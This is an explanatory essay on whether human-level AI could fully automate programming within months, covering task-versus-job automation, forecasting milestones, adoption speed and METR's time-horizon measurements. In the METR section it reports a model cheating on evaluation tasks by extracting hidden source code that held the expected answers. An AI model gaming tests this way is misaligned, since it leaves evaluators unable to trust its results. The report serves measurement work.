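# Could the sudden arrival of human-level AI fully automate programming within months?

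## What would count as a sudden arrival and as full automation?

Full automation of programming would mean that AI systems design, write, check and repair software with no human labour. Some forecasters and heads of AI companies think this could follow within months of human-level AI (also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any cognitive work a skilled person can do. They reason that programming is cognitive work, so a human-level AI could do it by definition. They add that because the AI is itself software, its owner could copy it and set the copies to work the same day, without building machines or training recruits.

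Doubters mostly accept the definition but dispute the speed. They expect AI to master some parts of a programmer's work years before others, question whether the world has enough computers to run all those copies, and point out that organisations are slow to change how they work. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) covers both positions. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be handling most software engineering end to end within six to 12 months. The article itself estimates that the effects of AI already in use would take more than a decade to spread through institutions, even if all progress stopped.

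Many jobs depend on the answer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,905,400 jobs for software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers in the United States in 2025. AI is also software, so an AI that could program without help might speed up the development of its successors. Experts disagree about what the same facts mean. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It describes some observers who see the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation of AI research is coming, and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

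Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Two people can agree on what AI does today and still give different answers, because one takes "programming" to mean writing code and the other takes it to mean a programmer's whole job.

### What programmers do besides typing code

A programmer who maintains the payroll software for a group of hospitals might be asked to update it because a new union agreement treats on-call hours differently. She has to find out what the payroll office thinks the agreement means, work out which parts of the system depend on the old rule, and choose a design that will not cause trouble next year. Then she writes the change. A colleague reviews it, she tests and releases it, and she watches what happens on the next pay day. If 300 nurses receive the wrong amount, she finds the fault, repairs it and explains it.

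O*NET OnLine, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, has a similar task list for software developers. It includes analysing users' needs and whether a design is feasible within time and cost limits, conferring with analysts and engineers, directing tests, correcting and adapting existing software, and writing reports.

Estimates of how programmers divide their week depend heavily on what counts as coding. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers how many hours they spent on 16 activities in the previous working week. Communication and meetings took about 12% of the time, coding about 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%, though the shares varied widely among developers. The survey covered one company during a security push, only 8% of those invited replied, and it dates from June and July 2024, before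 coding agents. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported spending more of their time writing code, 29%, followed by meetings at 17%, debugging at 14% and running tests at 10%.

*Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares studies of programmers' time and helps explain why estimates of coding vary. Surveys with fine-grained categories put active coding at roughly 11–16% of working time. The share passes 60% when "coding" includes related activities such as debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). In one observational study of 78 professionals over 3,148 hours, participants spent about 58% of their time understanding existing programs. Writing code in the narrow sense seems to take between a tenth and a third of the working week.

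The idea that writing code is the smaller part of software engineering long predates AI coding tools. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (Alenezi, 2026) traces it through three classic authors. Ian Sommerville defined software engineering as all aspects of software production, from requirements to later evolution. Fred Brooks argued that much of the difficulty lies in the conceptual structure of the problem, which better tools do not remove. Peter Naur thought a project's lasting asset was the theory of it in its builders' heads, which decays when they leave. Alenezi concludes that automating code production alone does not automate software engineering. That is correct, but Brooks and Naur were writing about tools that could not question a program's users, so the conclusion leaves open whether an AI could also learn the other parts.

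### Automating tasks and automating jobs

Task automation means that AI does some of the tasks in a job, while job automation means that it does all of them, so the employer needs no worker. AI already does many of the tasks in programming.

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands and act on the results. As of December 2026, coding agents can take a written request and then plan, write, run, test and revise the code over many steps with little human input. They often complete even very large tasks when the result is easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. But they still produce work that looks right and is wrong, which was the most common complaint when engineers in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) described how they had lost time.

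In August and September 2026, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt surveyed 171 people who use coding agents, asking who should do each of 19 activities (*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, 2026). Of the respondents, 66% assigned implementing a change and checking it with tests mainly or wholly to the agent, and 84% did so for throwaway prototypes. But 86% kept the final judgment that a change is ready to ship mainly or wholly for the human, and 83% did so for the decision about what a task must achieve. The respondents came through personal networks and LinkedIn groups, and most were from Germany, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The ordering of activities by how much goes to the agent is more robust, because developers who do not use agents gave nearly the same order, though they assigned more of every activity to the human.

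Now suppose the agent at the hospital group takes over 18 of those 19 activities, or 95% of the list. It reads the union agreement, emails questions to the payroll office, designs, writes and tests the change, and drafts the notice to staff. The programmer still has to judge whether the change is ready and answer for it if the nurses' pay comes out wrong. Doing that responsibly takes a programmer, because she has to understand the change. If the sign-off used to take two hours of a 40-hour week, she could now approve twenty times as many changes. Her employer might want that many, or might keep only one programmer in twenty. In either case, 95% of the activities are automated but the job itself is not.

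A milder change has already happened at the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), where management had ordered a doubling of output. The average developer's monthly count of pull requests (proposed code changes, submitted for review) rose from 21 to 43 by April 2026, while active working days went from 14 a month to 15. People kept doing the work, but the kind of work changed. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of participants reported spending less time writing code, and reviewing was the only one of six activities that they rated, by a small margin, as taking more time than before. One practitioner interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said, "We effortlessly write code, but we put a lot of effort into reviewing it".

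*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can already meet every stated goal of code review, faster and at a scale people cannot match. But it still keeps human oversight for architecture decisions with long-lived consequences, security-critical parts of regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. Programming would then need very few human reviewers, but it would not be fully automated.

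Ververs and her colleagues asked who *should* do each activity, rather than who could. An AI might judge readiness as well as any engineer, yet a hospital might still insist on having a named person to hold responsible. Full automation therefore requires both that AI can do the work and that people are willing to rely on it. There would still be customers, such as a payroll office, saying what they want from software.

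### Human-level, and sudden

The term "AGI" is so loose that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has mostly replaced it with narrower milestones. The milestone closest to human-level AI is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a somewhat higher bar than matching a skilled person. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) counts an AI as TED-AI if, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at the same time, since there might not be enough computing power, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

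Forecasts of full automation depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Taken literally, the two events should happen close together. The 69-year gap may exist because people asked about an occupation think of more than a set of tasks.

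"Sudden" is ambiguous too. It can mean a jump in ability, where one generation of AI helps with parts of the work and the next does all of it. It can also mean a short deployment lag, where little time passes between an AI being able to do some work and organisations relying on it. Either can happen without the other. A company might train a human-level system in one jump and then spend years persuading banks to trust it. Or ability might improve gradually over a decade, with each improvement reaching users overnight, until the last human task disappeared across the industry within a few months.

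AI's measured programming ability has risen steeply so far. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems from public software projects, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% by May 2026. Whether two and a half years counts as sudden depends on the comparison. The claim that programming could be automated within months of human-level AI is mainly about the deployment lag. It means that less than a year will pass between AI having the ability and nobody needing a programmer.

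### The Automated Coder milestone

Many forecasts quoted as dates for "automated programming" are for a milestone more modest than full automation. For example, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The Automated Coder test poses a choice that real companies do not have to make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's engineers would produce 100 units of software a month without AI, its AI would produce 110 without engineers, and the two together produce 500. The company passes the test because it would produce more without its engineers than without its AI. But losing all its engineers would cut output by 390 units a month, so it has no reason to lay anyone off and might well want to hire. Full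 automation would require the engineers to add nothing worth their wages to what the AI does alone, which the test does not measure.

The AI Futures Project's main text describes the Automated Coder as able to replace a project's entire coding staff. A footnote gives the exact condition. If the AI were deployed today with 5% of the company's computing power, it would be as productive on its own as human coders working without AI. The comparison is therefore with a company that doesn't use AI, and every leading AI company has used it for some time.

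The milestone also covers only coding inside one AI company. It leaves out what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, adds that skill at the level of the best human researchers. An earlier one, the superhuman coder of AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), demands more on speed and cost. It must do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. None of these milestones covers programming outside AI companies, such as maintaining a hospital's payroll software.

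It seems that an AI can write practically all of a company's code while the company would still rather keep its engineers than the AI. Observer reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, put the share of the company's code that AI writes at "pretty much 100%". That spring, the two lead forecasters at the AI Futures Project still placed the Automated Coder two years or more away, though they have since shortened their forecasts.

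### Three dates

When people ask when AI will automate programming, they may have any of three dates in mind:

1. AI can do the job. Some system exists that could perform every part of a skilled programmer's work, including the conversations and the repairs, whatever it costs to run.
2. AI companies stop needing programmers. The firms that build the leading models would gain nothing by employing human software engineers.
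3. Everyone else stops needing them. Banks, hospitals, governments and small businesses produce and maintain their software without programmers, whether on their own staff or at a supplier.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi similarly distinguishes between the time until an AI has some capability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until humans are out of the loop in AI research.

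The dates need not come in that order. An AI company has its own models, its own computers and staff who know where the models fail, so it might stop needing programmers while AI still could not handle some awkward job elsewhere, such as writing software for a pacemaker. There may also be too little computing power to use a capable system everywhere. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes this point about white-collar work in general: an AI able to automate most remote jobs could not necessarily take them all at once, and there might be enough computing power for a little over a quarter of such work in America.

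Programming is fully automated only when all three dates have passed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of developers and testers in the United States will grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, so it does not expect hospitals and banks to stop needing programmers before then.

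## Why might programming be fully automated within months?

People who expect a sudden change start from the first of the three dates, the day when some AI can do the whole of a skilled programmer's job. They then argue that AI companies and everyone else would stop needing programmers within months of that day. The steps lie scattered over essays, interviews and forum posts. In their strongest form, they are:

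1. An AI exists that can do everything a skilled programmer does, including finding out what users want, judging whether a change is ready and repairing what goes wrong.
2. Its owner can copy it at once, and every copy works as well as the original.
3. The copies need no factory, vehicle or body, only computers and a network connection.
4. A copy learns a company's code and procedures faster than a new employee would.
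5. A copy costs less than a programmer's salary.
6. Firms that go on paying programmers lose business to firms that don't, so they cannot afford to wait.

Therefore, within months of the AI's arrival, nobody needs programmers to produce or maintain software.

The argument gives no date for the AI itself. Somebody who expects human-level AI in 2050 can accept every step.

### How each step works

The first step holds for human-level AI by definition. An AI that matches skilled engineers chooses designs as well as they do, so it is a mistake to imagine it writing any program on request while engineers still choose the designs. In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Dickens (2026) criticizes the broader idea that AI will be a very powerful tool and people will go on deciding what to do with it. He argues that such an AI "replaces human labor and judgment across every domain". He was responding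 to animal-welfare campaigners who expected AI to solve the technical problems of cultivated meat while regulators and lobbyists carried on as before.

A trained model is easy to copy because it is a very large file of numbers. Loading the file onto a second set of computers produces a second worker with the same skills. In the essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google with a million AI software engineers, each with the judgment and unwritten know-how of its best human ones. The company would spread the cost of training over all the copies, so it could afford to give them far more expertise than it would pay to give any one employee. It could also copy a small team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work, but AI companies already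 serve their customers by running many copies of one model. The available inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model, limits how many they can run.

The third step separates programming from work such as driving or surgery, where somebody would have to manufacture the machines. Programmers already receive and deliver their work as files and messages, so automating it would not have to wait for robots. Even for robots, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects a delay of only a year or two after AI reaches the level of human geniuses, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong.

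A new programmer at the hospital group might take months to learn how the payroll system works and why it works that way. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes an AI that reads a company's entire internal chat and shared documents in minutes and picks up what the firm's other AI workers have already learned. If one copy worked out the on-call rules, the others could learn them from it.

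In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) finds that if computing power can do all economically valuable work, wages move towards the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. An employer would then have no reason to pay a programmer more than the replacement costs. Restrepo's result describes the long run, as computing power expands, and gives no timetable. The 2024 FAQ *Artificial General Intelligence*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, supposes, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that copies of an AI cost $0.10 an hour to run. At that price, a working year of 2,000 hours would cost about $200.

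If AI can do programmers' work for less money, competition will force firms to use it. Suppose two firms sell payroll software to hospitals. One replaces its 50 programmers with AI, halves its price and delivers the on-call change in a day. The other must do the same or lose customers as their contracts end. Firms have been quick to buy AI. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Those sales show that firms will pay for AI, but not that they will dismiss programmers for it.

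### The skilled immigrant

Doubters usually object that most technologies have taken decades to get from invention to wide use, and they see no reason AI should be different.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes a reply from Byrnes. He asks how highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants fit into a new economy straight away, and says a human-level AI could do whatever they do. He thinks doubters should be comparing AI with the arrival of a capable person.

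New technologies spread slowly because people have to learn how to use them and decide to adopt them. Spreadsheets were little use to a firm until its accountants had learned to use them and its managers had reorganised the office around them. A firm needs no such preparation to hire an experienced engineer who moves from Bangalore to Berlin. She knows what a software job involves, asks about what she doesn't know, and fills an existing post, so she is useful within weeks. A human-level AI could likewise take over a programmer's role as it stands, and colleagues could deal with it by email as they did with the programmer.

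A technology that replaces workers spreads as fast as employers choose to adopt it, whereas a tool spreads only as fast as workers learn to use it. For example, an illustrator may need years to get the best out of new drawing software, but a publisher can switch from the illustrator to an image generator in an afternoon.

Employers may be slow to adopt AI, but Byrnes also argues that human-level AI could start its own businesses, as immigrants do. His *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025) defines human-level AI as able to found and run companies, do research and learn new skills by itself. His FAQ imagines an owner who gives the AI some starting capital and asks it to found a company, then does the same with millions of copies. If established payroll suppliers spent five years discussing AI in committees, a supplier founded by an AI could take their customers in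 the meantime.

Patel thinks an AI would be easier to hire than any immigrant. Employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. But every copy of a model is as good as the one the employer tested.

The reply accounts well for the time workers take to learn a new tool, but less well for the time employers take to adopt one. Even a brilliant immigrant has to wait for an interview, a contract and a login, and few banks would let her change the payments system in her first week. Amodei expects extremely capable AI within a few years, yet he told Patel that it would spread fast "but not infinitely fast". He pointed to legal reviews, security permissions and old software that needs rewriting, and said that a large food-sales company adopts a product like Claude Code many months after a start-up does.

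Firms founded by AI would have limits too. In the discussion under *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, one commenter pointed out that the scarcest input, such as chips or electricity, would set the pace of growth. Byrnes answered that AIs would redesign products to avoid scarce inputs, though he agreed that growth would take some time. The same commenter thought economists and LessWrong's writers differ mainly in the abilities they expect AI to have. That seems right, since few people who picture a tireless, inexpensive and expert colleague think that firms would ignore it for decades.

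Patel accepts the immigrant comparison and concludes that if human-level AI would spread faster than new employees do, the slow spread of today's AI is a sign that it lacks important abilities. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the revenue of AI companies in December 2025 at about four orders of magnitude below what human-level AI would earn. He calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for what the models can't do.

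*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* predicts that even if all AI progress stopped today, people would use existing systems to automate most of the tasks in digital office jobs within ten years. On that view, much of the delay in automation comes from people who have not yet tried those systems.

Both positions can be true, because the imagined pause concerns tools, which people must choose to use, while Byrnes's immigrant acts on its own initiative. The slow adoption of coding agents is therefore poor evidence about how fast a human-level AI would spread. Byrnes did not think such an AI existed yet. In 2025 he wrote that a language model would fail if asked to found a company and run it for years, and he roughly estimated that human-level AI was 5 to 25 years away, though it could come sooner or later than that.

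### Why programming would come early

A human-level AI could do any desk job, so its arrival alone doesn't explain why programming would be automated before accountancy or law. *6 Reasons Why Programming Is Especially Exposed to AI Automation* (Sawicki, 2026) offers several reasons from a programmer's point of view. The work is intellectual, consists largely of language, and happens mostly through documents and code, with little direct contact with clients. Users also rarely know or care who wrote their software, whereas voters want a human politician and concert audiences want a human musician.

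There are also few legal obstacles to automating programming. Most countries require doctors and lawyers to have a licence, but not people who write ordinary software. Sawicki adds that doctors and accountants often have to take personal responsibility for their decisions, sometimes with a signature, while programmers rarely face punishment for errors in their code. He allows for exceptions in particular industries. Pacemaker software is one example.

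Automatic tests matter most, because they help both in using the AI and in training it. A test is a small program that checks whether another program gives the right answer, for instance whether a payroll program calculates the correct pay for twelve hours on call at a given rate. An agent can write a change, run the tests, read the failures and try again without human help. Developers also use tests to train models through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, the tests mark each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. A computer can do this millions of times a day. Nobody can mark novels that way, and Amodei lists writing novels, along with planning a mission to Mars, among the tasks he is slightly less sure about. For coding, he told Patel in February 2026 that he expected AI to handle the work from end to end within one or two years.

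Programmers have also published an enormous amount of their work, whereas few hospitals or law firms publish their files. Anyone can read the code of open-source projects, which often come with a record of every change, the discussion around it and the tests.

Finally, the people who build AI are programmers, so they can see at once whether a coding tool is any good. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code before the company sold it. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the finance company Ramp, called it the first commercial AI to directly improve productivity in a particular group of jobs, according to Infobae's *El creador de Claude Code prevé que los empleos de ingeniero* (2026).

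These reasons apply better to writing code than to the rest of a programmer's job. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) point out that tests can show whether a change works but are much worse at showing whether the code will be easy to maintain, whether the agent has understood a customer who cannot say exactly what he wants, or whether it has made a design decision that will be hard to reverse. If developers can't score those skills automatically, they can't easily train them by reinforcement learning. All three work at Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but the difficulty is real. They conclude that coding may be among the first white-collar work to be automated, but that programmers may be among the last white-collar workers to be replaced altogether. Replacing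 them would require an AI that could do nearly anything a person does at a computer, and by then AI would have taken over much other office work.

### Writing most of the code is a weaker claim

People often mistake forecasts that AI will write nearly all code for forecasts that programmers will disappear, and Amodei complained to Patel that he had been misread in this way. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months, and he thinks this came true at Anthropic and some of its customers. He calls this a very weak test, followed by AI writing every line, AI doing 90% of engineering tasks from end to end, AI doing all of today's tasks, and a 90% fall in demand for engineers. Even when AI does all of today's tasks, he expects engineers to find new work at a higher level. He does think demand will fall by 90%, but that would still leave one engineer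 in ten, so full automation goes beyond the last stage on his list.

History supports the distinction. Erdil and colleagues compare AI with compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run. Compilers produce nearly all machine instructions, yet people still work as programmers. In 2000, a web developer needed a lot of handwritten code to make a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. By 2025 it took a few lines, and there were more software engineers than in 2000.

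The clearest present case is Anthropic, whose engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to its *When AI builds itself*. The company still employs those engineers, and says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said in November 2026 that software engineering jobs would begin to disappear before the end of the year. But according to Infobae, he also thinks some people will keep the title and do more than they do now, working with designers and deciding what to build, and he can't say how long the change will take. That would be a different job, but it would still need people, and the first step of the argument requires an AI that can also decide what to build.

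### What follows if one step fails

Programming could be fully automated everywhere within months only if an AI could do the whole job, enough copies of it could run, it cost less than a programmer's salary, and firms were under strong pressure to switch. The argument could still hold without its other two steps, though only barely without the one about learning.

If no AI can do the whole job, the conclusion fails. Every copy of the AI would lack the same abilities and need a programmer to supply them. If AI acquires the missing abilities one at a time over several years, there is no single date from which to count the months.

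Suppose instead that the AI exists but a chip shortage limits how many copies its owner can run. The owner would use those copies where they earn the most, and an AI company might well choose its own research. That company could then stop needing programmers at the second of the three dates, while banks and hospitals waited for more data centres.

The need for a body is the weakest objection to full automation. Testing pacemaker software may require someone to connect a real pacemaker to an instrument, but a technician who has never written code could do that by following the AI's instructions. Automation would not be quite full, because people would still help produce some software, but hardly any of them would be programmers.

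If an AI took six months to learn a company's systems, as a person might, full automation would be delayed by little more than six months, since the first copy could pass on what it had learned. But an AI that couldn't learn on the job at all couldn't do the whole job, so the first step of the argument would fail too.

Patel thinks this is the real gap. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he recalls a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that nobody builds a training programme for every small judgment in every laboratory, and that people are valuable because they don't need one. He expects AI to take another five to ten years to learn from experience as well as people do.

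Amodei doubts that such learning is necessary. He told Patel that models adapt well to material they can take in at one time, and that they can already take in about a million tokens (words or parts of words). His answer is more convincing for programming than for biology, because code records much of what a newcomer needs to know. But nobody has written down what Naur called the theory of the program, the understanding in its builders' heads.

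If the AI cost more than a programmer, firms would buy it for urgent work and keep their staff for the rest. AI companies might pay the higher price, because a few months' lead can be worth billions to them. Other firms would begin the months-long shift to full automation only when the AI cost less than a programmer's salary.

Employers without competitive pressure would still save money by using a cheap and capable AI, but they could take as long as they liked to adopt it. A tax office has no rival that can take its taxpayers, and patients do not choose a hospital based on its payroll software. The new companies in Byrnes's reply could only offer such employers a contract.

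## Would human-level AI arrive all at once?

In the argument for automation within months, the months begin on the day an AI can do a programmer's whole job. If AI takes over the job piece by piece, firms will have adapted to most of the change before that day, unless the final piece matters far more than the others.

### Jumps in technology

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an AI Impacts review from about 2018, distinguishes a jump from ordinary fast progress by counting how many years of progress on the past trend an advance delivers at once. By that measure, chess programs jumped a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years are rare. AI Impacts had confirmed around five such jumps, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, so it started by assuming that any given technology probably wouldn't produce one.

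AI Impacts then considered reasons to think AI is an exception. One is that intelligence might rest on a single simple idea, so that whoever finds it goes from weak AI to strong AI in one step. AI Impacts replied that people have made many simple discoveries without causing a jump. Another argument is that humans are far more successful than other apes despite the small evolutionary distance between them. The main difference may be brain size, so a little more computing power might greatly improve a machine. But evolution wasn't selecting for the things people are now good at, and much of human success may come from language and shared knowledge. Also, if extra hardware helped that much, developers would have bought it long before AI came near the human level.

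The argument for a sudden arrival that is most relevant to programming is that one human-level AI could be copied a million times in days, causing a jump in the amount of intelligence in the world. AI Impacts pointed out that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to every computer quickly, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore amplify a jump, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. This reply is strong for coding agents, because AI companies already run many copies of them, and the first human-level programmer would probably replace a version that did most of the same things.

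AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing, though it called the question open.

### Steady progress can be very fast

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve, agrees that progress has been continuous and doesn't particularly expect a break in the trend. He still expects AI to go from matching experts to far surpassing them in less than a year. His essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, bases this forecast on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it.

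He estimated that training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations over four months, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. Producing one token takes about 10¹² calculations, so the computers that trained GPT-4 could produce three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 tasks at ten tokens a second each. He assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and ten times the training data, so training would take a hundred times as many calculations but producing a token only ten times as many. Two generations later, OpenAI could run tens of millions of copies. If each matched an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would grow from hundreds to tens of millions, and every later improvement would come much sooner.

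Davidson used "GPT-6" as a placeholder for that model. The GPT-6 that OpenAI released still falls short of people on work that needs judgment, so his condition hasn't been met. Part of the mechanism may already be at work, though. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did a year ago, mostly thanks to its own AI.

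### The last missing skill

Employment can change abruptly even when AI improves gradually. As long as the AI lacks one skill the job requires, the employer needs a person who has it, and that need ends when the AI gains the skill.

Suppose the hospital group has 20 programmers, who spend a fifth of their week on each of five skills: writing code, repairing faults, choosing designs, working out what users want, and judging whether a change is ready. The AI has a score for each skill, where 100 is the level of a skilled programmer. It starts at 90 for writing code, 70 for repairs and 50 for design, and gains 20 points a year in each of these three. It starts at 40 for both understanding users and judging readiness, and gains 15 points a year in the first and 10 in the second. These numbers are invented. The average in the table counts any score above 100 as 100.

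| Year | AI's average score | Skills below 100 | Programmers needed for the same amount of software | Programmers needed if demand grows with output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 73 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 84 | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| 3 | 91 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | 96 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 98 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the group wants only as much software as before, its programmers lose their jobs in stages. But by year four a programmer who only judges readiness can deliver five times as much software as in year 0, and the group may have a long list of systems it could never afford. In that case all 20 keep their jobs through year five and lose them in year six, although the AI's average rises by only two points. Most employers would probably fall between the two columns.

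By year six the AI would score 210 at writing code. AI Impacts discussed this effect using self-driving cars, which may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they can drive safely everywhere. It answered that people usually get such benefits earlier by working with the machine, as drivers do with satellite navigation. It allowed for exceptions, because a human driver can't benefit from the speed of a computer that can't drive safely. The hospital's programmers have the same difficulty, because they get the AI's code from the first year but a person still has to approve every change. Once changes no longer have to wait for a person, one that took a week might take an hour.

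Two things would soften the drop. A score of 95 for judgment might be good enough for a restaurant's website but far too low for a pacemaker, so AI would close the last gap at different times for different software. Price matters too. AI Impacts imagined a gun that became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better but much more expensive gun. Likewise, the first AI with every skill might cost about as much to use as the programmers it could replace.

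### How METR measures ability

Nobody has a reliable score out of 100 for each of a programmer's skills. The closest thing to a single measure of progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It ranks tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can mark. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228.
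2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. The AI attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and METR normally counts those as failures.
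4. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the task's length.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. Those figures make k about 0.8, which would put the 90% horizon at little more than an hour. An AI can thus have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two working days and still fail one in ten of the tasks that take a person an hour.

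The horizon measures how hard a task is, rather than how long the AI works. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people.

### The trend up to November 2026

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Its fit for models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a likely range of 104 to 158. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours in November 2025, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and the Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours in April. The rise from 12 to 17.4 hours in two months is close to what a 129-day doubling time would produce.

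In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's benchmark scores to estimate that Mythos would have a time horizon of around 40 hours at 50% success and six hours at 80%, which would be about six months of progress in two months. METR's central estimates were roughly half his figures or less, though its margins of error were wide enough to include both.

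The margins are wide because only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. Estimates of long horizons also depend more on how the data are analysed. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In June, METR (2026) could not get a robust measurement of the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

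Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the newest revision on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added much longer tasks and some that need judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. These figures do not show a slowdown yet.

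Progress sped up around 2024, but no single model has stood far above the trend. The trend is now so steep that steady progress is hard to tell from a jump. Going from tasks of a working week to tasks of a working year (2,000 hours) is a 50-fold increase, or between five and six doublings. At 129 days per doubling, that would take about two years. If a single release covered that distance, AI Impacts would count it as a two-year jump, well short of the ten-year jumps it calls rare.

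### What time horizons leave out

An AI with a working-week horizon may still be unable to do a programmer's week of work. METR's human testers start each task without knowing the project, and METR thinks its timings probably overstate how long an expert would need. Someone who had maintained the hospital's payroll system for years could finish many one-week tasks on it much sooner.

Average success rates also do not show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would not help an employer with the tasks it always fails. This pattern is what one would expect if the model lacked particular skills.

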